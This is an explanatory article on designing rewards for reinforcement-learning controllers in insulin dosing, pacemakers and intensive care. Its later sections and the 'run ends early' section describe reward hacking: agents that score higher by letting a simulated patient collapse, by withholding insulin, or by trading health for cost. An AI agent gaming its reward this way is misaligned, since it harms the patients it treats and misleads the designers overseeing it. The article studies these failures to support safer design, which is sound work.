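# Reward design and reward machines for safe reinforcement learning in medical control

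## How a treatment controller learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. It is best known for playing board and video games, but researchers have also applied it to medical treatment, to decide, for example, how much insulin to give, when to take a patient off a ventilator, or when a pacemaker should stimulate the heart. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) found 21 such studies in intensive care alone between 2010 and 2019, 16 of them about drug doses.

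In medical control, a controller adjusts treatment as the patient's condition changes, and each adjustment helps determine the patient's next condition. A learned controller follows whatever rule earned the most reward in training, so a mistake in the reward can lead to a mistake in treatment. In *From Text to Life*, a doctoral thesis on pacemakers, Komp (2024) gives this risk as the reason for deriving rewards from precisely written requirements. He uses reward machines, which are small finite-state machines that track what has happened so far and assign reward accordingly.

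### One insulin decision

The learning program is the *agent*, and what it acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Liu and colleagues compare a policy to a clinical protocol, though no clinician wrote the policy. A policy may be a table that lists an action for every state, or a neural network that takes a patient's measurements and outputs a dose.

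In an example with invented numbers, a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes no insulin, has a blood glucose of 220 mg/dL some time after dinner. The agent can give 0, 2 or 5 units of insulin now, and for simplicity it gives nothing more for four hours. The reward for each hour is 1 if the hour ends with glucose between 70 and 180, 0 if it ends above 180, and −5 if it ends below 70.

| Dose | Glucose after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours | Rewards | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
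|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 225, 220, 210, 200 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 units | 200, 170, 150, 140 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.44 | 0.88 |
| 5 units | 175, 120, 80, 60 | 1, 1, 1, −5 | −0.94 | 1.13 |

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the run, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

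The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the best choice is 2 units. At γ = 0.5, the low reading four hours away counts for only an eighth of its undiscounted value, and the best choice becomes 5 units, even though the patient and the reward function are the same. The discount factor should therefore be chosen as carefully as the size of the penalty. Early and late reward often conflict in medicine. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) make the same point about disease remission in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, where the treatment that helps soonest may not be the best one for the patient.

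The underlying mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, which Komp defines by a set of states $S$, a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and the discount factor γ. $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A patient does not respond to 2 units in the same way every evening, so the agent maximises the expected return, averaged over the possible outcomes.

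The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, and earlier history adds nothing.

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

Whether this assumption holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. After a reading of 120, glucose will follow a very different course if 5 units of insulin are still acting under the skin than if none are. If the state contains only the glucose reading, the agent has to treat both cases alike. Adding the insulin still acting, the recent glucose trend and the last meal to the state brings the model closer to meeting the assumption.

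Algorithms differ in how they get from rewards to a policy. In one common family the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$s'$ is the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The first time a 5-unit dose leads to a reading of 60, the reward of −5 lowers only the estimate for the last step before the low. On a later run, that lowered estimate reduces the estimate for the step an hour earlier, and over further runs the correction reaches the dose itself. The agent needs many runs to learn this, and some of them must end in a low.

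### Simulators and past records

Researchers cannot ask patients to supply those runs. Harry Emerson, who led a University of Bristol study of insulin dosing, says in The Engineer's *reinforcement learning shows promise for diabetes dosing* that trial and error could expose a real patient to unsafe doses. His group ran its experiments on the field's standard simulator, UVA/Padova, which was developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. It uses equations to model how glucose and insulin move through the body, with different parameters for each virtual patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Many reinforcement learning researchers use simglucose, an open-source Python version that reproduces the 2008 model with thirty virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

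There is no equally standard heart model for pacemakers. Komp, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) built their own in *Show, Don't Tell*. It can beat normally or show one of several rhythm disorders, and its natural rate drifts at random.

The alternative is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent never acts during training. It learns from hospital records of patients' states, what the clinicians did and what states followed. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, recommend this because it avoids the ethical and practical problems of experimenting on patients in real time. However, a record shows only the outcome of the treatment actually given, so when an agent recommends something else, the researchers have to estimate what would have followed. One sepsis study that Liu and colleagues review used records of 5,565 patients and estimated that hourly glucose targets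 chosen by the agent would cut 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%. The researchers calculated that figure from new patient histories, which they generated using transition frequencies in their own training data, without treating any patients to the agent's targets.

Some groups combine the two and learn a simulator from records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, fitted a patient model to the records of 12,981 hospital patients and trained a dosing policy against it. On held-out patients from the same data, the model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL), which is a third of the width of the policy's target glucose range.

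### Insulin and glucose

That range is 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), and trials commonly report the share of time patients spend in it. Glucose becomes dangerous after a smaller move below the range than above it. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) counted glucose below 54 mg/dL as clinically significant hypoglycaemia. They counted hypoglycaemia as severe if glucose fell below 40 mg/dL or the patient needed another person's help. They counted high glucose as a safety event only above 360 mg/dL. Glucose could therefore rise 180 mg/dL above the range before the trial recorded a safety event, but fall only 16 mg/dL below it.

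The lopsidedness has a medical reason. Low glucose can kill quickly, and CTSA CCOS's *AI Tool Predicts Low Blood Sugar in Hospital Patients* lists seizures, coma and heart rhythm disturbances among the effects of severe cases. High glucose does most of its harm over years by damaging blood vessels, though a patient with far too little insulin can also become dangerously ill within a day or so.

Insulin is also slow. A rapid-acting dose under the skin takes perhaps 15 minutes to begin working, peaks an hour or two later and lasts several hours. Trial protocols reflect that timescale. In *Postprandial Glycemic Control With Automated Insulin Delivery With Control‐IQ Technology* (2026), participants received their mealtime insulin 15 minutes before eating, and *Comparison of pharmacodynamics and pharmacokinetics of ultra‐rapid‐acting insulin aspart* (2026) required participants to arrive with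 no mealtime dose in the previous five hours. A controller that reacts only to the present reading will see glucose still high half an hour after a dose and give another, and it cannot remove the insulin when the combined effect arrives later. Meals add to the difficulty because glucose may start to rise before the controller has any sign that the person has eaten. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, report that most current commercial systems still depend on the user to announce each meal.

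### The pacemaker's clock

A pacemaker works on a much shorter timescale. Each heartbeat starts in the atria, the upper chambers, and the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, contract roughly 150 to 250 milliseconds (ms) later. In bradycardia, the heart beats too slowly or drops beats. The pacemaker detects the heart's own activity through wires that end in the heart muscle, and can send a pulse down the same wires. Beats that the heart produces itself are called *sensed*, and beats that the device causes are called *paced*.

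A pacemaker's three-letter code gives the chamber it paces, the chamber it senses, and how it responds to a sensed beat. A VVI device paces the ventricle, senses the ventricle, and is inhibited by a sensed beat, meaning that it cancels its scheduled pulse. Its main setting is the *lower rate interval*, the longest it may wait after a heartbeat before pacing. Komp's worked example sets this to 1000 ms, or 60 beats a minute.

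Suppose the device paces at time zero. For the next 350 ms, the *refractory period*, the heart muscle is recovering and the device does not count any signal as a new beat. For roughly the first 25 ms it ignores signals altogether, because the pulse may have swamped its amplifier. A signal at 700 ms does count, so the device cancels the pulse due at 1000 ms and restarts the main interval. Another beat 500 ms later has the same effect. A signal 200 ms after that beat falls inside the refractory period and might be noise, or a stray impulse that moved no blood. The device restarts the refractory period but not the main interval, so if no more signals arrive, it still paces 1000 ms after the last beat that counted.

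Pacing too often is also a fault, because each unneeded pulse drains the battery and brings replacement surgery sooner. Komp puts the risk of infection from that surgery at roughly 4%.

A DDD device paces and senses both chambers and must keep them in step. Komp's example splits the 1000 ms into 250 ms from atrial beat to ventricular beat and 750 ms from there to the next atrial beat. If the heart doesn't produce the expected beat by the end of either part, the device supplies it. Because the ventricles now follow the atria, a fast atrial rhythm could make them beat too fast, so an *upper rate limit* sets the shortest time allowed between a ventricular beat and the next ventricular pace. Suppose the limit is 600 ms, an atrial beat comes 350 ms after the last ventricular beat, and the device is set to wait 200 ms before pacing the ventricle. The pulse would fall at 550 ms, so the device holds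 it for another 50 ms. But that delay would push the next atrial pace past the lower rate interval, so Komp needs another rule that starts the atrial countdown when the held pulse was originally due. Because of interactions like this, his list grows from 14 numbered requirements for VVI to 33 for DDD.

At every *tick*, or step of the controller's clock, the learning agent of Komp and colleagues chooses whether to pace the atrium, pace the ventricle or do nothing. The right choice is nearly always to do nothing.

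### Trials on patients by late 2026

Clinicians have tested reinforcement-learning insulin advisers on small groups of patients, but learned pacemakers have run only on simulated hearts. Wang and colleagues tested their insulin adviser on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, with physicians free to reject its doses. Average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL without severe hypoglycaemia. However, the trial had no comparison group, and the policy had also learned to imitate clinicians' prescriptions, so the result is weak evidence of what the reward contributed. Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, tested an adviser for people with type 1 diabetes; the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah, describes a phone app and a target of 15 participants. Larger trials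 have tested other kinds of AI. Ying and colleagues randomised 149 patients and found their machine-learned adviser no worse than senior physicians, but they do not describe it as reinforcement learning. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and included seven randomised trials. The methods they list include neural networks that copy an existing insulin controller, but not reinforcement learning. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes an insulin policy that was tested on patient records and compared with clinicians' doses. In the work that Ibrahim and colleagues review, reinforcement learning for fully automatic insulin pumps was tested only on virtual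 patients. The closed-loop chemotherapy dosing that *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) mentions was also tested only on virtual patients.

### Rules about a moment and rules about time

Some safety rules for these devices, such as "glucose is above 70", can be checked from a single reading, so a reward function that uses only the current state can score them. The rule "pace if no beat has come for one second" also depends on earlier readings. The pacemaker's wires detect nothing both at the tick when the second runs out and at the tick before it, but a pulse is required at the later tick and is an error at the earlier one.

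A designer can get around this by adding a timer to the state. The reward function can then use the time since the last beat, and the Markov assumption holds again. VVI pacing needs only a few such timers. In DDD pacing, the proper response to a ventricular signal also depends on whether an atrial beat came first, whether the heart or the device produced it, and which periods were still running. The designer has to decide which of these facts the state must include and when to reset each one. Insulin dosing has similar rules, such as a cap on the total dose in any four hours or a limit on how long glucose may stay under 70, and a single glucose reading can't show whether the controller has followed them.

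## How numerical rewards for treatment are written by hand

The after-dinner insulin example used a reward with only three values. Anyone who writes a reward for treatment has to decide what to measure, how steeply the penalty rises as a reading gets worse, how to weigh one goal against another, when to give the reward, and what happens if the patient dies before the run is over. Researchers have no standard answers. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of an adviser for people with type 1 diabetes, points out that diabetes projects tend to use their own formulas.

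Some of these formulas fit on one line. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) weights time below 70 mg/dL by −3, time above 250 by −2 and time between 180 and 250 by −1. Others have many terms. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores stable glucose, insulin used, meals eaten and the spacing of actions over the day. The formulas also differ in when they score glucose. Because insulin acts slowly, the reward in *GUIDE* adds up scores for predicted glucose at twelve points over the next hour, so a decision is scored on where glucose is heading.

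### Insulin after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends an hourly insulin dose during the first day after the operation. Its reward depends on which of five bands the glucose reading, $x$ mg/dL, falls in:

| Glucose reading | Reward | Course across the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | −1 | Flat |
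| From 70 up to 140 | $3x/175-2.2$ | Climbs from −1 to 0.2 |
| From 140 up to 180 | 0.2 | Flat |
| From 180 up to 220 | $5.6-0.03x$ | Drops from 0.2 to −1 |
| 220 or more | −1 | Flat |

The researchers then subtract $0.001a^2$ for a dose of $a$ units.

A glucose reading of 150 mg/dL earns the maximum, 0.2, because guidelines for critically ill patients recommend 140 to 180. A reading of 100, normal in a healthy person, earns −0.49, about the same as 203. Readings of 40, 65 and 230 all earn −1, even though 65 is a mild low, 40 can cause seizures, and 230 rarely does serious damage within an hour. The dose penalty can also make a more dangerous reading score higher than a less dangerous one. An hour at 40 with no insulin scores −1, while an hour at 230 with a 10-unit dose scores −1.1.

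The researchers kept the rewards small, with a floor of −1, to make training more stable. The return still separates 40 from 65 to some extent, since a deep low usually lasts longer and each further hour adds another −1. But the discount factor is 0.67, so the second hour's reward is multiplied by 0.67 and the third's by 0.45. The researchers chose this value to focus the agent on roughly the next three hours.

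Despite this reward, GLUCOSE recommended cautious doses. It recommended less insulin on average than clinicians gave when blood glucose was below 180 mg/dL, and more when it was above 200. The largest disagreements came near 140, where clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Two endocrinologists also wrote hourly doses for ten patients from the main dataset, using the whole record. GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by 0.9 units on average, while the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97. For ten patients from other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two intensive care physicians who did not know which plans were GLUCOSE's rated its plans at least as safe as those of senior colleagues.

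The study also estimated returns from the records: 0.0 for GLUCOSE against −1.29 for clinicians in the main dataset, and −0.63 against −1.02 in the other hospitals. The second comparison is fairer, because the researchers trained 200 models and picked the one that did best on the main dataset's test patients. Neither comparison could show a tendency towards very low glucose, because both use the reward that gives glucose readings of 40 and 65 the same score.

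Other parts of the design probably made up for the flat floor. The reward already falls steadily as glucose drops from 140 to 70, so the agent loses points before glucose gets too low. The training algorithm also discourages doses unlike those in the records, and the researchers capped every dose at 10 units. Only 7.6% of patients in the main dataset ever had a reading below 70. No patient has received GLUCOSE's doses, so nobody knows how often they would cause a reading of 40.

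### The glucose risk index

Many groups start from a formula that diabetes researchers devised to summarise a patient's readings. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* gives it as

$$\text{risk}(x)=10\,\Big(1.509\,\big[(\ln x)^{1.084}-5.381\big]\Big)^2$$

The patient's low glucose index is the average risk across all readings, with the risk counted as zero for any reading that isn't below 112.5 mg/dL. The high index is calculated the same way, using the risk of the readings above 112.5.

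The penalty is asymmetric to match the lopsided glucose scale. The logarithm and the exponent stretch the low end of the scale and compress the high end, so that 70 and 180 lie equally far from the safe centre, as do 20 and 600. Squaring that distance gives a risk of about 8 at 70 and 180, as *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* also reports, and about 100 at 20 and 600. *Diabetes Technology* describes the same range, from 0 at 112.5 to 100 at the extremes. In ordinary units, risk rises much more steeply on the low side. A reading of 40 has a risk of 36, which high readings reach only at about 311.

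The designer has to judge how lopsided the penalty should be. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* compares the index with another published curve, the Magni risk function, which has its minimum at a glucose level near 139 and assigns a risk of 22 to a level of 70 but only 3 to a level of 180.

Because the agent maximises reward, designers must negate the index, and they often change its values for low glucose as well. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) adds a penalty of −15,000 for any step predicted to end at or below 39 mg/dL. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* modifies an earlier reward whose only special penalty was for readings below 40. The earlier reward stayed fairly high between 40 and 70, which could leave the agent insensitive to mild lows, so the new version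 falls smoothly to zero across that range. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* uses a sudden change instead. Its reward is a small squared-error term around 120 while glucose is between 80 and 180, and −10 everywhere else.

| Glucose, mg/dL | Heart surgery reward, before dose penalty | Minus the risk index | Weights of −3, −2 and −1, over one hour | Flat −10 outside 80–180 |
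|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1 | −36.4 | −3 | −10 |
| 65 | −1 | −10.4 | −3 | −10 |
| 150 | 0.2 | −2.9 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 230 | −1 | −18.0 | −1 | −10 |

Of these four, only the risk index scores 40 and 65 differently. It also penalizes 230 more than 65, while the weighted time bands penalize 65 three times as much as 230.

### When a run ends early

A reward equal to minus the risk index is never positive, which causes a problem if a simulated run stops when the patient collapses. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent with only negative rewards can raise its total by ending the run sooner. In the paper's simulator, a day has 480 steps. If good control keeps the index at 5 all day, the total is −2,400 before discounting. If the index instead averages 40 for 30 steps and the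 patient then collapses, the total is −1,200, so the agent scores higher by letting the patient collapse.

A very large penalty for collapse would reverse that order, but Zhao and colleagues report that a wide spread of reward values works poorly in training. They keep every reward between 0 and 1, so that each step of survival adds reward. The reward falls as the index rises, is halved outside 70 to 180, and is zero below 50.

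The learning algorithm also treats a collapse differently from the end of the simulated day. When the day ends, it adds an estimate of future reward, since a real patient would go on living, but it adds nothing after a collapse. In tests on thirty virtual patients, the controller kept glucose in range for a median of 87% of the time with no collapses, though a separate module also corrected its doses.

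### Nine rewards for one virtual patient

To isolate the reward's effect, researchers have to hold everything else fixed. In an early study that did this, *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, Tejedor and Myhre (2020) trained the same algorithm with nine different rewards on one virtual patient, then tested each policy on 100 simulated runs of 36 hours. The patient ate four meals a day and misjudged their carbohydrate content by up to 30%. A fixed formula set the mealtime insulin, and the agent controlled the pump's background flow. When glucose fell too low, the agent could only switch the pump off.

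| Reward | In range, % | Low, % | High, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from 108 mg/dL | 89.8 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 from 72 to 180, otherwise 0 | 86.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Minus the risk index | 86.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Steep penalty for lows, 0 for highs | 88.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Squared distance from a moving target | 89.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| No agent, standard insulin plan | 83.5 | 2.4 | 14.1 |

The squared-distance reward kept glucose in range longest, but glucose was also low for more of the time than under the standard plan. The moving target, under which highs should come down gradually and lows should come up fast, gave almost the same time in range with no lows. A designer who compared only time in range would have picked the less safe policy.

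The risk index did surprisingly badly for a penalty that weights lows more than highs, probably because it penalizes only deep lows heavily. It gives a reading of 65 the same risk as one of about 194, so an agent can accept a mild low after a meal in exchange for a smaller peak. The reward with the steep penalty gives a reading of 65 a score of −54 and every high reading a score of 0.

In a second test, the patient took more insulin with each meal, and glucose was low 14.7% of the time under the standard plan. This fell to 2.5% with the squared-distance reward and 0.1% with the moving target. Results varied widely between runs, and one virtual patient is too few to show which reward would be best for others.

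### Survival or organ function

In intensive care, researchers can reward survival directly. The usual reward is zero during the stay, then +100 if the patient leaves the unit alive and −100 if the patient dies. Researchers don't have to decide which measurements matter. But dozens of decisions are judged by a single number, and a strong patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one dies despite good care.

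The designer must also choose when to measure the outcome. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, count only deaths in the unit, because the agent has no control over what happens after discharge. The drawback is that the agent still receives +100 for a patient who dies three days after leaving.

Step-by-step rewards score the patient's condition along the way, often with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use a common version for comparison:

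$$r_t=c_0\tanh(n_t)+c_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t)+c_2\tanh(L_{t+1}-L_t)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of organ systems with a score above zero, and $L$ is blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The formula penalises illness only if the coefficients are negative, and the last step adds a term for survival. The value of tanh is 0.76 for one affected organ system, 0.96 for two and almost 1 for three or more, so going from two affected systems to five barely changes the first term. The heart surgery reward has a similar problem, since it is the same at 40 mg/dL as at 65.

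When a reward combines interim scores with survival, its designer has to decide how much weight to give each. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much the weights matter, using the records of 1,118 intensive care admissions for Covid-19. They trained 69,120 models to set the ventilator's pressure and oxygen. The interim rewards followed changes in how well the lungs exchanged gas, and the final reward combined survival, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. The researchers used six weightings of the interim rewards against the final reward. Of the 138,240 policies they derived, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those did poorly under the other weightings.

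### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Step-by-step rewards can also change the agent's objective in a way that allows reward hacking. If the agent gains a point whenever the SOFA score falls by one and loses nothing when it rises, the agent earns more from a patient who keeps relapsing and recovering than from one who stays well.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids that particular problem. The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how good each state looks, and adds to the ordinary reward

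$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be minus the SOFA score, with γ = 0.99. An improvement from 8 to 6 earns 2.06, and the relapse from 6 to 8 costs 1.92. After discounting, the round trip comes to 0.16, exactly what the agent would have earned if SOFA had stayed at 8 for both steps. Over a whole run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

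If the potential is zero at the end of every run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Xu and colleagues credit the proof to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The shaping helps the agent learn sooner which actions lead to good outcomes, but it does not correct mistakes in the original reward.

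### medR

Xu and colleagues borrow the form of this shaping for medR, a method in which language models write the reward. They regard survival as too noisy a training signal, so they leave it out and use the change in potential as the reward itself, minus a cost for treatment:

$$R=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

The guarantee doesn't apply when there is no original reward, but the potentials at intermediate steps still cancel. Over a whole stay, the agent's total reward is the discounted potential at the last step, minus the potential at the start and the penalty for treatment. A smoother course in between doesn't increase this total unless it needs less treatment or ends the stay sooner.

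A language model first uses summary statistics to choose the most relevant measurements by majority vote over several rounds, and clinicians check the choice. The model then writes a set of candidate reward functions as code. In the published sepsis example, the score for mean blood pressure peaks at 75 mmHg, and readings lose weight as they age, so a 12-hour-old value counts for 14% as much as a fresh one. The whole potential halves every 48 hours. The method picks the candidate that best balances its correlations with survival and stable SOFA scores, with up-to-date measurements, and with improvement relative to the amount of treatment given.

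The researchers trained policies on the records of 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 patients on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. They estimated each policy's return (higher is better) under a separate reward written by the language model DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the clinicians' own treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| +100 or −100 at the end | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
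| Step-by-step | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The clearest gain for medR over the other rewards is in ventilation. In sepsis its confidence interval overlaps with that of the step-by-step reward, and in dialysis it overlaps with those of all the other rewards. The scores also depend on criteria for good care that came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1. The survival reward's low scores in sepsis and ventilation may partly reflect criteria other than survival.

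Asking a language model for a reward in a single step gave less consistent results. In the sepsis task, code from GPT-5 led to a score of −28.7 and code from Qwen3-Max to −15.2. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested direct prompting on three simulated problems, including insulin dosing. Even when the prompt described the intended reward in extreme detail, the generated reward was often no closer to it than when the prompt gave no description.

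### Learning the goal from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues took the goal from clinicians' discharge summaries. They used a language model to score the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed, 3 meant survival with severe unresolved complications, and 5 meant a good recovery. On 150 summaries that three clinicians also scored, the model's scores matched the clinicians' about as closely as the clinicians' scores matched one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

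The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each four-hour step, so that stays with higher scores would have higher totals. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two stays, the modelled probability that stay $i$ was the better one is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training gave more weight to pairs with widely different scores and to summaries with more information about the sepsis itself.

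The learned reward correlated more strongly with recovery than the hand-written ones did. Its correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a survival-only reward and 0.30 for the SOFA and lactate formula. Its correlation with death was slightly weaker, at −0.57, compared with −0.64 for the survival-only reward and −0.63 for the formula.

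Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm. They tested whether patients did worse when their clinicians' treatment was further from a policy's recommendations, rather than comparing estimated returns, because the rewards differed. The link with deaths was about as strong for the policy trained on the learned reward as for those trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. The learned reward's policy had the strongest link with days free of organ support and time to recover from shock. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, but the effects were smaller.

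These are associations, and the learned policy's preference for light treatment makes them hard to interpret. Patients whose condition worsens tend to need more fluid and more drugs to raise their blood pressure, so their treatment differs widely from a policy that recommends little of either. They also tend to do worse, whether or not the policy's advice would have helped them. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but that cannot account for how their condition changed afterwards.

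## Why a plausible reward can produce unsafe treatment

Most of the rewards described so far rank ordinary treatment sensibly. Designers tend to test a reward by picturing typical patients and checking that better days score higher. During training, however, the agent also tries treatments that nobody pictured and keeps those with the highest return. Some of these treatments score well only because the reward formula leaves something out.

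### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers call this *reward hacking*, but they have struggled to define it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that defining it is difficult because a definition needs a test for what counts as a reasonable proxy. Training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward (the score for what the designer really wants) would make treatment worse, but nobody would call that negated reward a proxy. The definition also needs a threshold for how poor the treatment must be, because an agent whose treatment is mediocre has not necessarily hacked its reward.

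They settle both matters by comparison with a *base policy* $\pi_0$, which could be the insulin plan that a patient already follows. While the base policy runs, each step gets two scores, one from the proxy reward $\tilde R$ and one from the true reward $R$. The proxy is a reasonable one if the correlation between the scores, ρ, is above zero:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\right]$$

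$J(\pi_0,R)$ is the average reward per step under the base policy, with later steps discounted, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The formula takes how many standard deviations the proxy and true rewards each lie above or below their own averages at a step, multiplies the two figures, and averages the products over all steps.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, trained on such a proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

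$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)$$

The correlation covers only situations that the base policy reaches. If a patient's usual plan rarely lets glucose climb very high, most of the harm comes from lows, and a reward that counts only lows will correlate well with the patient's health. But an agent trained on that reward can avoid every low by giving no insulin at all. Glucose then rises to levels that the usual plan never produced, so the correlation did not cover them. Tejedor and Myhre tested a reward of this sort, with a steep penalty for lows, but it did little harm because their agent did not control the mealtime insulin.

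### Cost and health in the same simulator

Two groups have studied reward hacking with simulated diabetes patients using the same two quantities, the patient's health risk and the cost of treatment, but gave these quantities opposite roles.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how the effects of a faulty reward change as agents become more capable. Their insulin agent chose a dose every five minutes, using the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy reward favoured lowering a glycaemic risk score from the same research as the glucose risk index. The true reward favoured lowering the expected cost to a patient of limited means, at $1,350 for an emergency visit after low blood glucose and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Agents with larger neural networks reduced the risk score further than those with smaller ones, but they used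 more insulin and their treatment cost more overall.

At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A plan that uses five extra units a day adds $584 a year, so it saves money only if it prevents at least one visit about every two years and four months. A patient who has to ration insulin might reasonably prefer the cheaper plan. A clinician is unlikely to call the more expensive plan unsafe, since it lowers the risk. The experiment shows an agent serving one goal better and another worse, and whether that counts as hacking depends on whose goal is the true one. The paper is inconsistent about the true goal, because its summary table gives the glucose objective as minimising health risk.

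Laidlaw and colleagues made cost the proxy and health risk the true reward, and here the treatment did become dangerous. Cost and health risk were correlated under the base policy, which had a health score of −72,600, where zero would mean no risk. The agent trained on cost alone scored −599,000, more than eight times as bad. This may be because the cost covered only insulin and episodes of low glucose. Giving less insulin reduces both, while high glucose adds nothing to the cost.

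Pan and colleagues classify faulty proxies by the mistake behind them. A *misweighted* reward contains the right goals in the wrong proportions, as when a formula penalises lows too little compared with highs. An *ontological* error replaces the goal with a different quantity, such as money instead of health. A reward has the wrong *scope* if it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, like the survival reward that excludes deaths after a patient leaves intensive care.

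One study tested nine faulty proxy rewards across insulin dosing, traffic, a pandemic and a video game. In five cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. In one traffic task, smaller networks merged cars onto a highway normally, while larger ones stopped the merging cars because that raised the average speed of the other cars. The insulin agents changed gradually. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated even during reward hacking, so a designer who checks only the correlation can miss the hacking.

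### A penalty for lows that led to more lows

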